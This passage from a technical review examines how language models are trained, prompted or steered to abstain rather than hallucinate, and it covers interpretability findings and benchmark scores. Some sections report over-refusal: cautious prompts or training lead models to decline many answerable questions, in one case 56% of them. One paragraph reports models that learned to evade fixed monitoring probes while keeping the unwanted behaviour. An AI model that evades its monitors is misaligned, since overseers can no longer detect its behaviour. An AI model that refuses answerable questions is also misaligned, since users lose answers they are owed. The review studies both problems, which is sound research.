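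A filter is much easier to adjust than a trained model. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of nine settings, the three rewards produced coverage (the share of questions answered) within a range of five percentage points. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the abstention reward from −1, the same as for a wrong answer, to −0.9 reduced coverage sharply, and further increases had little effect.

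The two approaches can also be combined. On TriviaQA, a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B with a probe matched the accuracy-trained model with a probe. On the other two question sets, it sometimes did better at low coverage and did worse at higher coverage. The combination cannot recover a right answer that the model has declined to give.

### Asking for caution in the prompt

The easiest alternative is to ask the model to abstain when it is unsure. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA without changing any weights. One prompt only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The paper's own prompt, also called I-CALM, asks for a confidence score, states payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions.

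| Model | No request for caution | "I don't know" prompt | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 right, 52 wrong | 23 right, 6 wrong | 36 right, 20 wrong |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56 right, 44 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31 right, 66 wrong | 0 right, 0 wrong | 22 right, 23 wrong |

A prompt can therefore remove many errors, but the same sentence that halves Gemini's wrong answers stops Llama from answering at all. *Dr. No* (2026), which mainly studies models that answer questions about images, calls such prompts a "coarse global control" because they also make the model refuse more questions it could answer.

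Models do not respond to stated payoffs as Chow's rule prescribes. When Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for an error from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but its error rate among attempted answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the stated abstention reward from 0.4 to 40, however, cut the rate to 28.5%.

The Qwen3-14B experiment compares prompting with training directly, because every model's prompt included the same request for caution. The request alone left 34 wrong answers in 100, and variant C reduced this to 6. Prompting does better when the missing evidence should have been in the prompt. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions with documents that were sufficient, missing or contradictory. For GPT-4o, an instruction to abstain cut unjustified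 answers from 30% to zero, but the model also refused one of the ten answerable questions. A filter that checked whether answers were consistent left 18%. It failed mainly when two documents disagreed, because the model picked one and consistently repeated its answer. The test is too small to rank the methods, but any filter that relies on agreement between answers can miss an error the model makes every time.

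Training can also do no more than shift the balance between answering and refusing. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. In a test with retrieved documents, one of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three models were on or near the best trade-offs between answering and abstaining that 40 configurations of other models had already reached.

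### Training an aid into the weights

If a prompt or a correction makes a model more careful, a developer can try to make the effect permanent through context distillation. A "teacher" model writes with the helpful text in its context, and a "student" model learns to write the same way without it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with prompts for answering medical questions and classifying unsafe content, among others. Developers could try the same approach on RLFR's corrections, which prevented about a third of the base model's unsupported claims when present in the text.

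The closest test of factual caution used activation steering instead of filtering. Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations as it runs. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained the effect of steering into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested the model without steering.

They first sampled ten answers to each question. If at least seven were right, they called the question known, and if at least seven were wrong, unknown. They then averaged the model's activations at one layer over each group. For an unknown question with activations a, the target is

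t = a + α(average for unknown questions − average for known questions)

where α sets the strength of the push. Known questions get a push in the opposite direction. Training adjusts the weights of that one layer until it produces the targets by itself, and the new weights replace the old ones. Nobody labels questions as known or unknown at test time, so the layer has to tell them apart from the activations it receives.

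| Held-out questions | Unknown questions answered anyway | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| TriviaQA | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |

The trained model kept much of the benefit in its weights, but its accuracy on known questions fell by six or seven points. Live steering reduced hallucinations about as well, but applying it to late layers ruined the model's answers to known questions. The paper also reports a large improvement on EntityQA, a question set not used in training. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two accuracies for the untrained model on those questions (95.8% and 88.6%).

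The grading may overstate how well the method works. A program counted any reply containing a phrase such as "do not have information" as an abstention, regardless of the rest of the reply. In one published example, the trained model's reply includes a statement that it has no information about a priest named Father Jean Bernard, followed by claims about a different priest. If those claims are false, the reply is still a hallucination, but the program counts it as an abstention.

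Distillation can also make a model less accurate when its prompt includes the text it learned to do without. *When Context Returns* (2026) found this in most of the settings tested, and some answers that had been right without the text became wrong with it. A developer who trains the effect of a cautious prompt into a model would therefore need to test the model both with and without the prompt, since users may well add similar instructions.

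## Evidence from inside the model

A model that makes fewer false claims after training may have learned to use signals already present in its activations that a claim may be false. Training may instead have changed its word choices in ways that avoid some errors without using those signals. Error counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but activations and token probabilities provide some further evidence.

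### Warnings that go unused

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict which answers were wrong in two Mistral models and two Llama 3 models. The signal was clearest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Given one wrong and one right answer by Mistral-7b-Instruct to TriviaQA questions, the probe rated the wrong one as more doubtful 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best measure based on the model's output scores achieved 75%, and asking the model whether its answer was true achieved 74%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's lead over the output scores was smaller, at 83% to 79%. The probes also lost this lead on tasks that needed different skills from the training task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, so the signal they detected was not a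 general signal of truth.

Part of the signal that warns of an error is present before the model answers. A probe that read the end of the question scored 76% for Mistral and 77% for Llama. The signal is strongest after the model has written the answer, when the model can only retract what it wrote. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 models, proposes that the signal has two sources, one that depends on information from the question and one contained in the answer itself. If so, only the first can help a model avoid an error in its first draft.

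Gemma, the base model in RLFR, shows a similar gap. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among 256 of its interventions, the share of caught false claims that Gemma fixed or correctly retracted doubled from 17% to 34%. When Gemma instead graded the same candidates in writing, on a scale of 1 to 10, the share reached only 22%. But the probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded interventions, and Gemma did its written grading without such training, so some of the probes' advantage may come from the labels.

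More recent work looks for the right answer itself. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions from PopQA that open models of up to 14 billion parameters got wrong. They checked whether the first token of the right answer was easier to decode from the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type. In a substantial fraction of failures it was, under three decoding methods, yet the model's final scores favored another token. Whether the right token wins depends on

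margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

The researchers raised the final layer's support for the right token to the level typical of each model's successes. In most of the models, this ranked the right token first in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The activations often contain enough evidence to begin the right answer but not enough to finish it. A model needs less information to abstain than to correct itself, which may be why retractions were easier to learn than corrections in RLFR.

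### What the warning tracks

A probe may detect something that only correlates with truth. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* raises the possibility that an apparent "unanswerable" signal tracks plausibility instead. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the signal mostly tracks whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

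Researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 prompts about facts such as birthplaces. For each prompt, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average right answer did, they classed it as an associated hallucination, such as giving Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. They classed the other errors as unassociated, such as guessing "Portland" for someone the model has no information about.

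| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| How often detectors rank an error as more doubtful than a right answer | 48–69% | 86–93% |
| Refusals after training to refuse this type | 33% | 82% |

The last row comes from separate training runs, each of which also trained the model to keep its right answers. The errors that were hard to detect were also hard to train the model to refuse. These associated errors are more common for popular subjects. Among prompts about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14% produced associated errors and 34% unassociated ones, compared with 1% and 94% for the least-viewed subjects. Training that relies on this signal should therefore work best on guesses about obscure subjects and leave many errors about famous ones.

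The signal may not be specific to the model either. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard tests, probes predicted a model's correctness about as well from another model's activations as from its own. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide any signal specific to one model. A general sense of which questions are hard would still help a model abstain, but it wouldn't reveal gaps in knowledge particular to that model.

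Even a crude signal of familiarity can serve as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, an undated blog post by kalomaze, describes a single linear layer, trained on top of a frozen Qwen3-8B, that learned to favor doubt about invented researchers and confident answers about famous ones. About 300 steps of training with the layer's scores as the reward taught the model to question the invented people while still answering about the real ones. An earlier run, with unequal numbers of real and invented people and no limit on the reward, made the model more likely to deny knowing real people. Famous and invented people are the easiest cases to separate, so the experiment provides little evidence about associated errors.

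### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this group, and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves the "can't answer" features active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

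This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognizing his name had probably switched off the default. This explanation fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that associated errors cluster around popular subjects.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to answer. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Their unanswerable questions included ones with no definitive answer and ones whose supporting text was missing. Just before the model writes its first token, they compute

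margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin favors answering. The margin's sign matched the model's response 97.6% of the time. Depending on the model, 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin.

The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers gave each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to turn every dial up or every dial down. They classed components whose dials stayed up despite downward pressure as commitment-promoting, and those whose dials stayed down despite upward pressure as abstention-promoting.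 The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, they outnumber the abstention-promoting components by more than two to one in every model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up first, and that the later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse it. They tested this by multiplying each group's output by up to three.

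| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Strengthening the components that promote abstention made the models more cautious but no better at choosing when to abstain. The share of unanswerable questions they wrongly answered fell by about ten percentage points, while the share of answerable questions they wrongly refused rose by about the same amount. Adding a small network that took each component's contribution as a separate input raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 points and cut wrong refusals to 12.7%. The components therefore contain information that the model does not use well when it adds their contributions together. Training would have to change how the model combines these contributions,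 because only amplifying the abstention-promoting components would not make it better at choosing when to abstain.

Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more often, and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The commitment-promoting components evidently help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so the mechanism is more than one group of components promoting answers and another promoting abstention.

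In Anthropic's account, the model declines to answer by default, while Nguyen and colleagues describe a commitment to answer that builds up early. Both could be right, because a familiar topic might switch off the default before the model detects that it lacks the necessary information. No experiment has tested this. The two studies also used different models and methods, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the main errors that training a model to be cautious is meant to reduce.

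The circuit may also help explain why the model doesn't use the warnings. Its push towards abstaining is late and weak, which best fits one of the reasons Prasad and colleagues suggested, a poor connection between fact-checking and output. Earlier training that rewarded confident answers could also have weakened the push. Prasad and colleagues had supposed that the model might check a claim earlier in the network than it writes it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that the push to abstain came late.

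### What RLFR changed in the token probabilities

To see where training had changed the model, Prasad and colleagues compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives each possible token v a probability p(v) and the other gives it q(v), then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

with the sum taken over all tokens. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over the tokens in supported and unsupported claims. They put the base model's probabilities first (as p) for text written by the base model, and the trained model's first for its own text.

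| Text written by | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 | 31% |
| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 | 24% |

The paper's main text lists the difference as 10–20%, but the figures shown here, from its detailed results, are larger. All four values are small. If the base model were split evenly between two tokens, a shift to 58% and 42% would give a divergence of about 0.013, and a shift to 59% and 41% would give about 0.0165. The values vary considerably from answer to answer, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.012, but over roughly a thousand answers that variation is too small to explain the difference between the averages.

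Targeted caution would produce a larger change on unsupported claims, but a uniform change could too. Suppose training shifts the log-odds of one token by 0.32 everywhere. The divergence is about 0.013 where the base model gave that token a 50% chance, but only about 0.0005 where it gave 99%. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, which is why output scores can predict errors. The same shift would therefore produce a larger divergence on false claims, even if training had taught the model nothing about which claims are false. Comparing supported and unsupported claims on which the base model was equally uncertain would help rule this out, but the paper includes no such comparison.

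The divergence also does not show the direction of the change, so the model could have moved from one false name to another. According to the paper's index of results, the values come from one run per model, with interventions inserted in the text. The policy reduction, however, is for answers written without interventions.

The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on the data used for the correction and retraction probes, without reinforcement learning, and this model could serve as a control. The fine-tuning improved its interventions but did not reduce unsupported claims in its ordinary answers. If its probabilities also changed more on unsupported claims, that difference would be a poor sign of caution.

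### Whether the trained model uses the warning

The published counts allow a more direct check. If training taught the model to act on its internal warnings, unsupported claims that the monitor can detect should have fallen more than those it misses. These are the averages per answer, with no interventions in the text:

| Unsupported claims | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
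| Caught by the monitor | 10.90 | 9.57 | −12% |
| Missed by the monitor | 6.64 | 6.20 | −7% |

The detectable claims did fall more, accounting for about three-quarters of the total reduction. This is modest evidence that training made some use of the warning. But the monitor's probes were trained on the base model's activations. If they worked slightly less well on the trained model's activations, they would miss more unsupported claims, which would produce part of the same pattern. Either way, the trained model still writes nearly ten unsupported claims per answer that the monitor can detect, so most of the warning remains unused.

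Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes, trained on the base model's activations, still worked on the trained model's. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, using each model's activations in turn. The chosen interventions fixed or correctly retracted 55.3% of the caught claims with the trained model's activations and 55.5% with the base model's, so training had not disrupted the signals these probes use. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the model's behavior was easier than changing its representations. But the test covers interventions rather than first drafts, and signals should survive in a model that has changed very little. The test also doesn't show that the trained model relies on these signals.

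Probes can fail in other training setups. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on harmfulness and honesty in which training could adjust the activations directly to lower a probe's score. Models learned to evade fixed probes and kept the unwanted behavior. When the researchers kept updating the probes, behavior improved, and newly trained probes could still detect the target property. RLFR rules out this kind of evasion by using a frozen base model. The trained model could still have found wording that the probes score too highly, but Gemini's grades of its interventions also improved, which suggests the gains were real.

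Prasad and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of how interventions work. They fed answers from the base and trained models into the base model and grouped the tokens by how similar their activations were. In the trained model's answers, each flagged claim clustered with its intervention, and successive interventions resembled one another. The base model's answers showed no such pattern. Because the base model processed both sets of answers, the difference reflects what the trained model wrote, not changes in its own activations.

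A causal test would be to remove the doubt signal from the trained model's activations as it writes, then count unsupported claims again. If the 10% policy reduction disappeared, but remained when an equally large, unrelated signal was removed instead, the model must have learned to use the doubt signal. If the reduction remained without the doubt signal, training must have worked in some other way.

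## What released models show

Most of the trained models described so far are small open models that researchers modified for experiments. Commercial models are harder to study because their developers keep the weights private and disclose little about the training, but anyone can ask them questions and count the wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with its AA-Omniscience benchmark, giving models expert-level questions but no tools and instructing them to answer only if confident.

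### How the benchmark works

Jackson and colleagues used a program built on a language model to write the questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The program also removed or rewrote ambiguous questions. One draft question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. That could have many answers, so the revised question asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers tried each question on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard, so error rates on it do not show how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

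A grading model labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. The net score is the percentage of correct replies minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the penalty reward with λ = 1. A model that always abstained would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark launched in November 2025.

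The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. It measures how readily a model guesses rather than how reliable its answers are. Among the first models tested, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Leaving aside partly correct replies, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

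In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, which removes questions that had been published or become too easy, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the original questions (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% on version 1.1 four weeks later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell only from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may partly explain why Argon's rate fell more. When the answer key is wrong, a well-founded answer counts as an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors of a model that seldom guesses.

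### The latest scores

The table shows results on version 1.1 per 100 questions. Some entries are calculated from scores that Artificial Analysis had rounded, so they could be off by about a point. Selective risk here leaves out partly correct replies.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
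| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–77 | 14–21 | 9–14 | 59% | 15–24% |

The ranges for GPT-6.2 Astra come from its accuracy rank. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its accuracy second only to Fable 5.2's, and therefore above Opus 5.5's. Its accuracy is at most 77%, because three settings of Fable hold the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 77% to 79%.

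Fable probably has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, yet it gives fewer wrong answers because it has the right answer more often. The Gemini models guess far less than the others but also give fewer right answers. Which model is best depends on how many right answers one wrong answer should cancel out. If it cancels out one, Fable leads by a wide margin. If it cancels out more than about three, Carbon moves ahead of Fable, and at more than about four, Argon moves ahead of Carbon.

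A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%, after Carbon at medium effort and Argon. On the original version in September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model.

### How guessing changed from one release to the next

The original version was used for almost a year, long enough to follow two families of models. The table again gives results per 100 questions.

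| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |

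Gemini 3 Pro's rate comes from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and its accuracy comes from Jackson and colleagues' online results. Jackson and colleagues also recorded net scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for GPT-5.5, and the rates for those two models are calculated from these scores.

Gemini 3 Pro guessed almost every time it didn't know the answer, and Argon seldom did. Argon gave about 31 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 6 fewer right ones. If the same number of answers had disappeared at random, about 22 of them would have been right. Google's models therefore became more cautious, mostly on questions they would have answered wrongly. The caution may still have removed more than six right answers per 100 questions, because Argon may know things that Gemini 3 Pro did not, and its new right answers would offset some of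 the lost ones. KARL's comparison with its base model hid lost answers in the same way.

Carbon was slightly less cautious than Argon. On version 1.1 at high effort, it gave 10 more right answers per 100 questions and two or three more wrong ones. About four-fifths of the additional answers were right, which could mean that Carbon has more knowledge, answers at a lower level of confidence, or both.

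OpenAI's models changed less steadily. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 92%, but wrong answers fell from 49 to 38 per 100 questions. The later model answered more questions correctly and abstained less often. The large drop in guessing came with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for this model, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrong answers halved, while accuracy rose four points. Part of this gain was lost by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

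There is little sign that developers improved their scores by training on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published in 2025. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average and were almost perfectly correlated.

### The same model with more time to think

Many commercial models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. A model uses the same weights at every setting, so comparing settings shows how much the hallucination rate changes with extra computation alone.

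The effort setting makes almost no difference to Fable 5.2's hallucination rate. On version 1.1, its accuracy is 77% at high effort, 78% at xhigh and 79% at max, and its net scores are 64, 65 and 67. These figures imply hallucination rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%. The differences are well within the rounding error of about six points in either direction.

GPT-6 Astra's net score was similarly flat on the original version, at 44 with high effort and 43 with both xhigh and max. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model wrote 25.6 million tokens at high effort and 54.3 million at max on the firm's wider set of tests. Writing twice as much text therefore did not improve the balance of right and wrong answers, although both counts can rise without changing the net score.

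Carbon's rate of guessing unexpectedly rose with more reasoning, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. Perhaps longer reasoning more often produces a candidate answer to which the model assigns high confidence. The rate alone doesn't show whether the extra reasoning also produced more right answers.

Carbon's settings differ by only seven points, while Carbon at high effort and Fable at max differ by about 46. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain why Google's models guess so much less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Differences in the weights are the most likely explanation. But some of the Google models' caution might disappear without the prompt's instruction to abstain if unsure. Every model received that instruction, and Google may have trained its models to follow it more closely. The prompt experiments by Zong and colleagues showed how much models can differ in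 their response to such instructions.

### What developers measure themselves

Few people ask a chatbot for the heating value of coal coke. Developers can test their models on prompts closer to real use, because they have the conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company compares two new ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced. It used three sets of prompts:

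- typical ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts;
- conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model;
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

A grading model with web access looked for factual errors, and OpenAI measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the others.

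The conversations that users had reported somewhat favor a new model, because an older model failed on them and even an equally good replacement would avoid some of those errors by chance. This can't explain the whole result, since Sol improved about as much on the other two sets. Shorter responses could also account for some of the improvement. On HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations, Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters and GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If Sol was also briefer on the factual prompts, that would lower the share of responses with an error, but not necessarily the share of claims that were wrong.

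OpenAI says that the grader could search the web, but not whether the models being tested could. The 60% reduction could therefore come from changed weights, better use of search, or both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a year earlier, reported results with and without browsing, and the improvement over o3 was much larger with browsing. But the two tests used different kinds of questions, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to search alone. Isolating the effect of search would require testing the same two models on the same prompts, with search on and off.

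A model can make far fewer errors in ordinary conversations and still guess when it doesn't know. GPT-5.6 Sol made 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's prompts but had a 92% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The two tests may have used different versions of Sol, since OpenAI kept a July version in its coding product and put an updated one into ChatGPT in August. The results are compatible either way, because greater knowledge or better searching reduces errors on common questions without making the model more willing to say "I don't know" when asked an obscure one.

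Developers' figures can also shift without any change in the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post that launched GPT-6 Astra. The first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal OpenAI test. Three hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. When rates are this low, a few points can noticeably change the comparison. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's by the first pair of figures and 79% lower by the second. Both results agree in direction with the halving of wrong answers that Artificial Analysis measured independently.

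### Why training's share remains unknown

Prasad and colleagues could credit their 10% to training because they had the model from before and after it and changed nothing else. Nobody outside Google can make that comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon. Argon may be larger, trained on more recent text, or built from a different pretrained model. Google might have rewarded abstention directly, as TruthRL does, or Argon's caution might be a side effect of training for something else, and the scores are not enough to tell which. OpenAI's description of how it trained Sol and Luna doesn't resolve this question for its models either, since it covers the sources and filtering of the data but not what the training rewarded.

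Outsiders also reach these models only through the developer's service. Even when a test removes search, the service could still be using hidden instructions or a separate checker. Artificial Analysis lists its Fable 5.2 results with a "default fallback", which probably means that another model answers when Fable's safeguards block a request. If so, some of those replies don't come from Fable's weights. Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone with enough hardware can run them with nothing else attached. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a hallucination rate of 51% in the first AA-Omniscience results, among the lowest at the time.

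Developers and testers could still learn more from the commercial models without publishing any weights. They could ask each question three times: once with an instruction to abstain if unsure, once without it, and once with a demand for a best guess. The forced guesses would measure what the model knows, as they did for Chen, Asai and colleagues. Comparing the other two conditions would show how much of the caution depends on the prompt. For Gemini, the forced guesses would also show how many of the answers Argon withholds are right.

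## Tests of whether the caution lasts

Most of the results so far come from testing a model soon after training, on single questions, with a prompt the testers chose. After release, the model's caution could fail on subjects the training left out, disappear when someone trains the model further, weaken when a user insists on an answer, or fade over a long answer or conversation. A model that passes a test for one of these failures may still show the others.

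Most studies of how models lose caution start from ordinary chat models, and their results may not hold for a model trained specifically to abstain. Researchers trained the TruthRL and KARL models to abstain by rewarding them for it. Ordinary chat models also decline some questions, but their developers rarely explain how the models came to do so.

### On unfamiliar questions

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used one set of questions to train two models to abstain, then tested them on three other sets. Their method, GeoDe, uses a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. GeoDe discards the three-quarters of the training questions for which the probe's predictions are least certain. It then trains the model to answer the remaining questions that the probe predicts it will get right, and to say "I don't know"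 to the rest.

The training questions came from TriviaQA. The researchers scored the models with

reliability = 2HT / (H + T)

H is high when the model still correctly answers the questions it could answer before training. T is high when it abstains on most of the questions it used to get wrong and on few others. A low value of either lowers the score. The table compares models trained with GeoDe to the same models before training, prompted to abstain if uncertain.

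| Test questions | Llama3-8B: prompt only → GeoDe | Qwen3-8B: prompt only → GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (as in training) | 48.8 → 77.1 | 63.2 → 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 → 64.0 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 10.4 → 68.3 | 57.6 → 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 → 30.7 | 19.5 → 21.7 |

Training improved Qwen by 14 points over the prompt alone on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, but by only about two points on the others, so most of the gain did not carry over. Llama improved on every dataset, but its huge gain on SciQ mostly reflects a low baseline, since with the prompt alone it hardly ever abstained when it should have.

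This fits the earlier TruthRL and NQ-Open results, where trained models kept some ability to pick out doubtful questions but answered too readily on unfamiliar material.

*DeclineCraft* sets a harder test with questions about Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding items. The models receive passages from wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in those pages and 300 concern later additions, such as copper horse armor. On those 300, a model must reply that it lacks the information. A reply that copper horse armor doesn't exist counts as a "premise denial", which is a failure because the model has no basis for that claim.

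The researchers tested three models that other teams had trained to abstain. Two were different sizes of Trust-Align, which was trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The third was Abstain-R1, which was trained through reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what was missing. The table shows how often each model abstained. For the two untrained models with the ordinary prompt, the values in the second column are estimates based on their accuracy figures.

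| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36% | 2% | 33 points |
| Trust-Align 3B, trained from it | 89% | 56% | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57% | 4% | 53 points |
| Trust-Align 7B, trained from it | 90% | 57% | 32 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 76% | 24% | 52 points |
| Abstain-R1 3B, same prompt | 88% | 27% | 61 points |

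Training made Trust-Align 3B abstain about 54 points more often on both kinds of question, so the gap in abstention rates stayed the same. Among answerable questions, it was only slightly more likely to refuse those the untrained model got wrong. The untrained model scored 43% on the questions Trust-Align refused and about 57% on those Trust-Align attempted. Trust-Align scored 52% on the questions it attempted, barely better than the untrained model's 50% on all the questions it attempted. A user would get fewer than half as many answers, and they would be about as unreliable as before.

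The benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align had learned not to give. This explains little of the 56%, because the search found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions.

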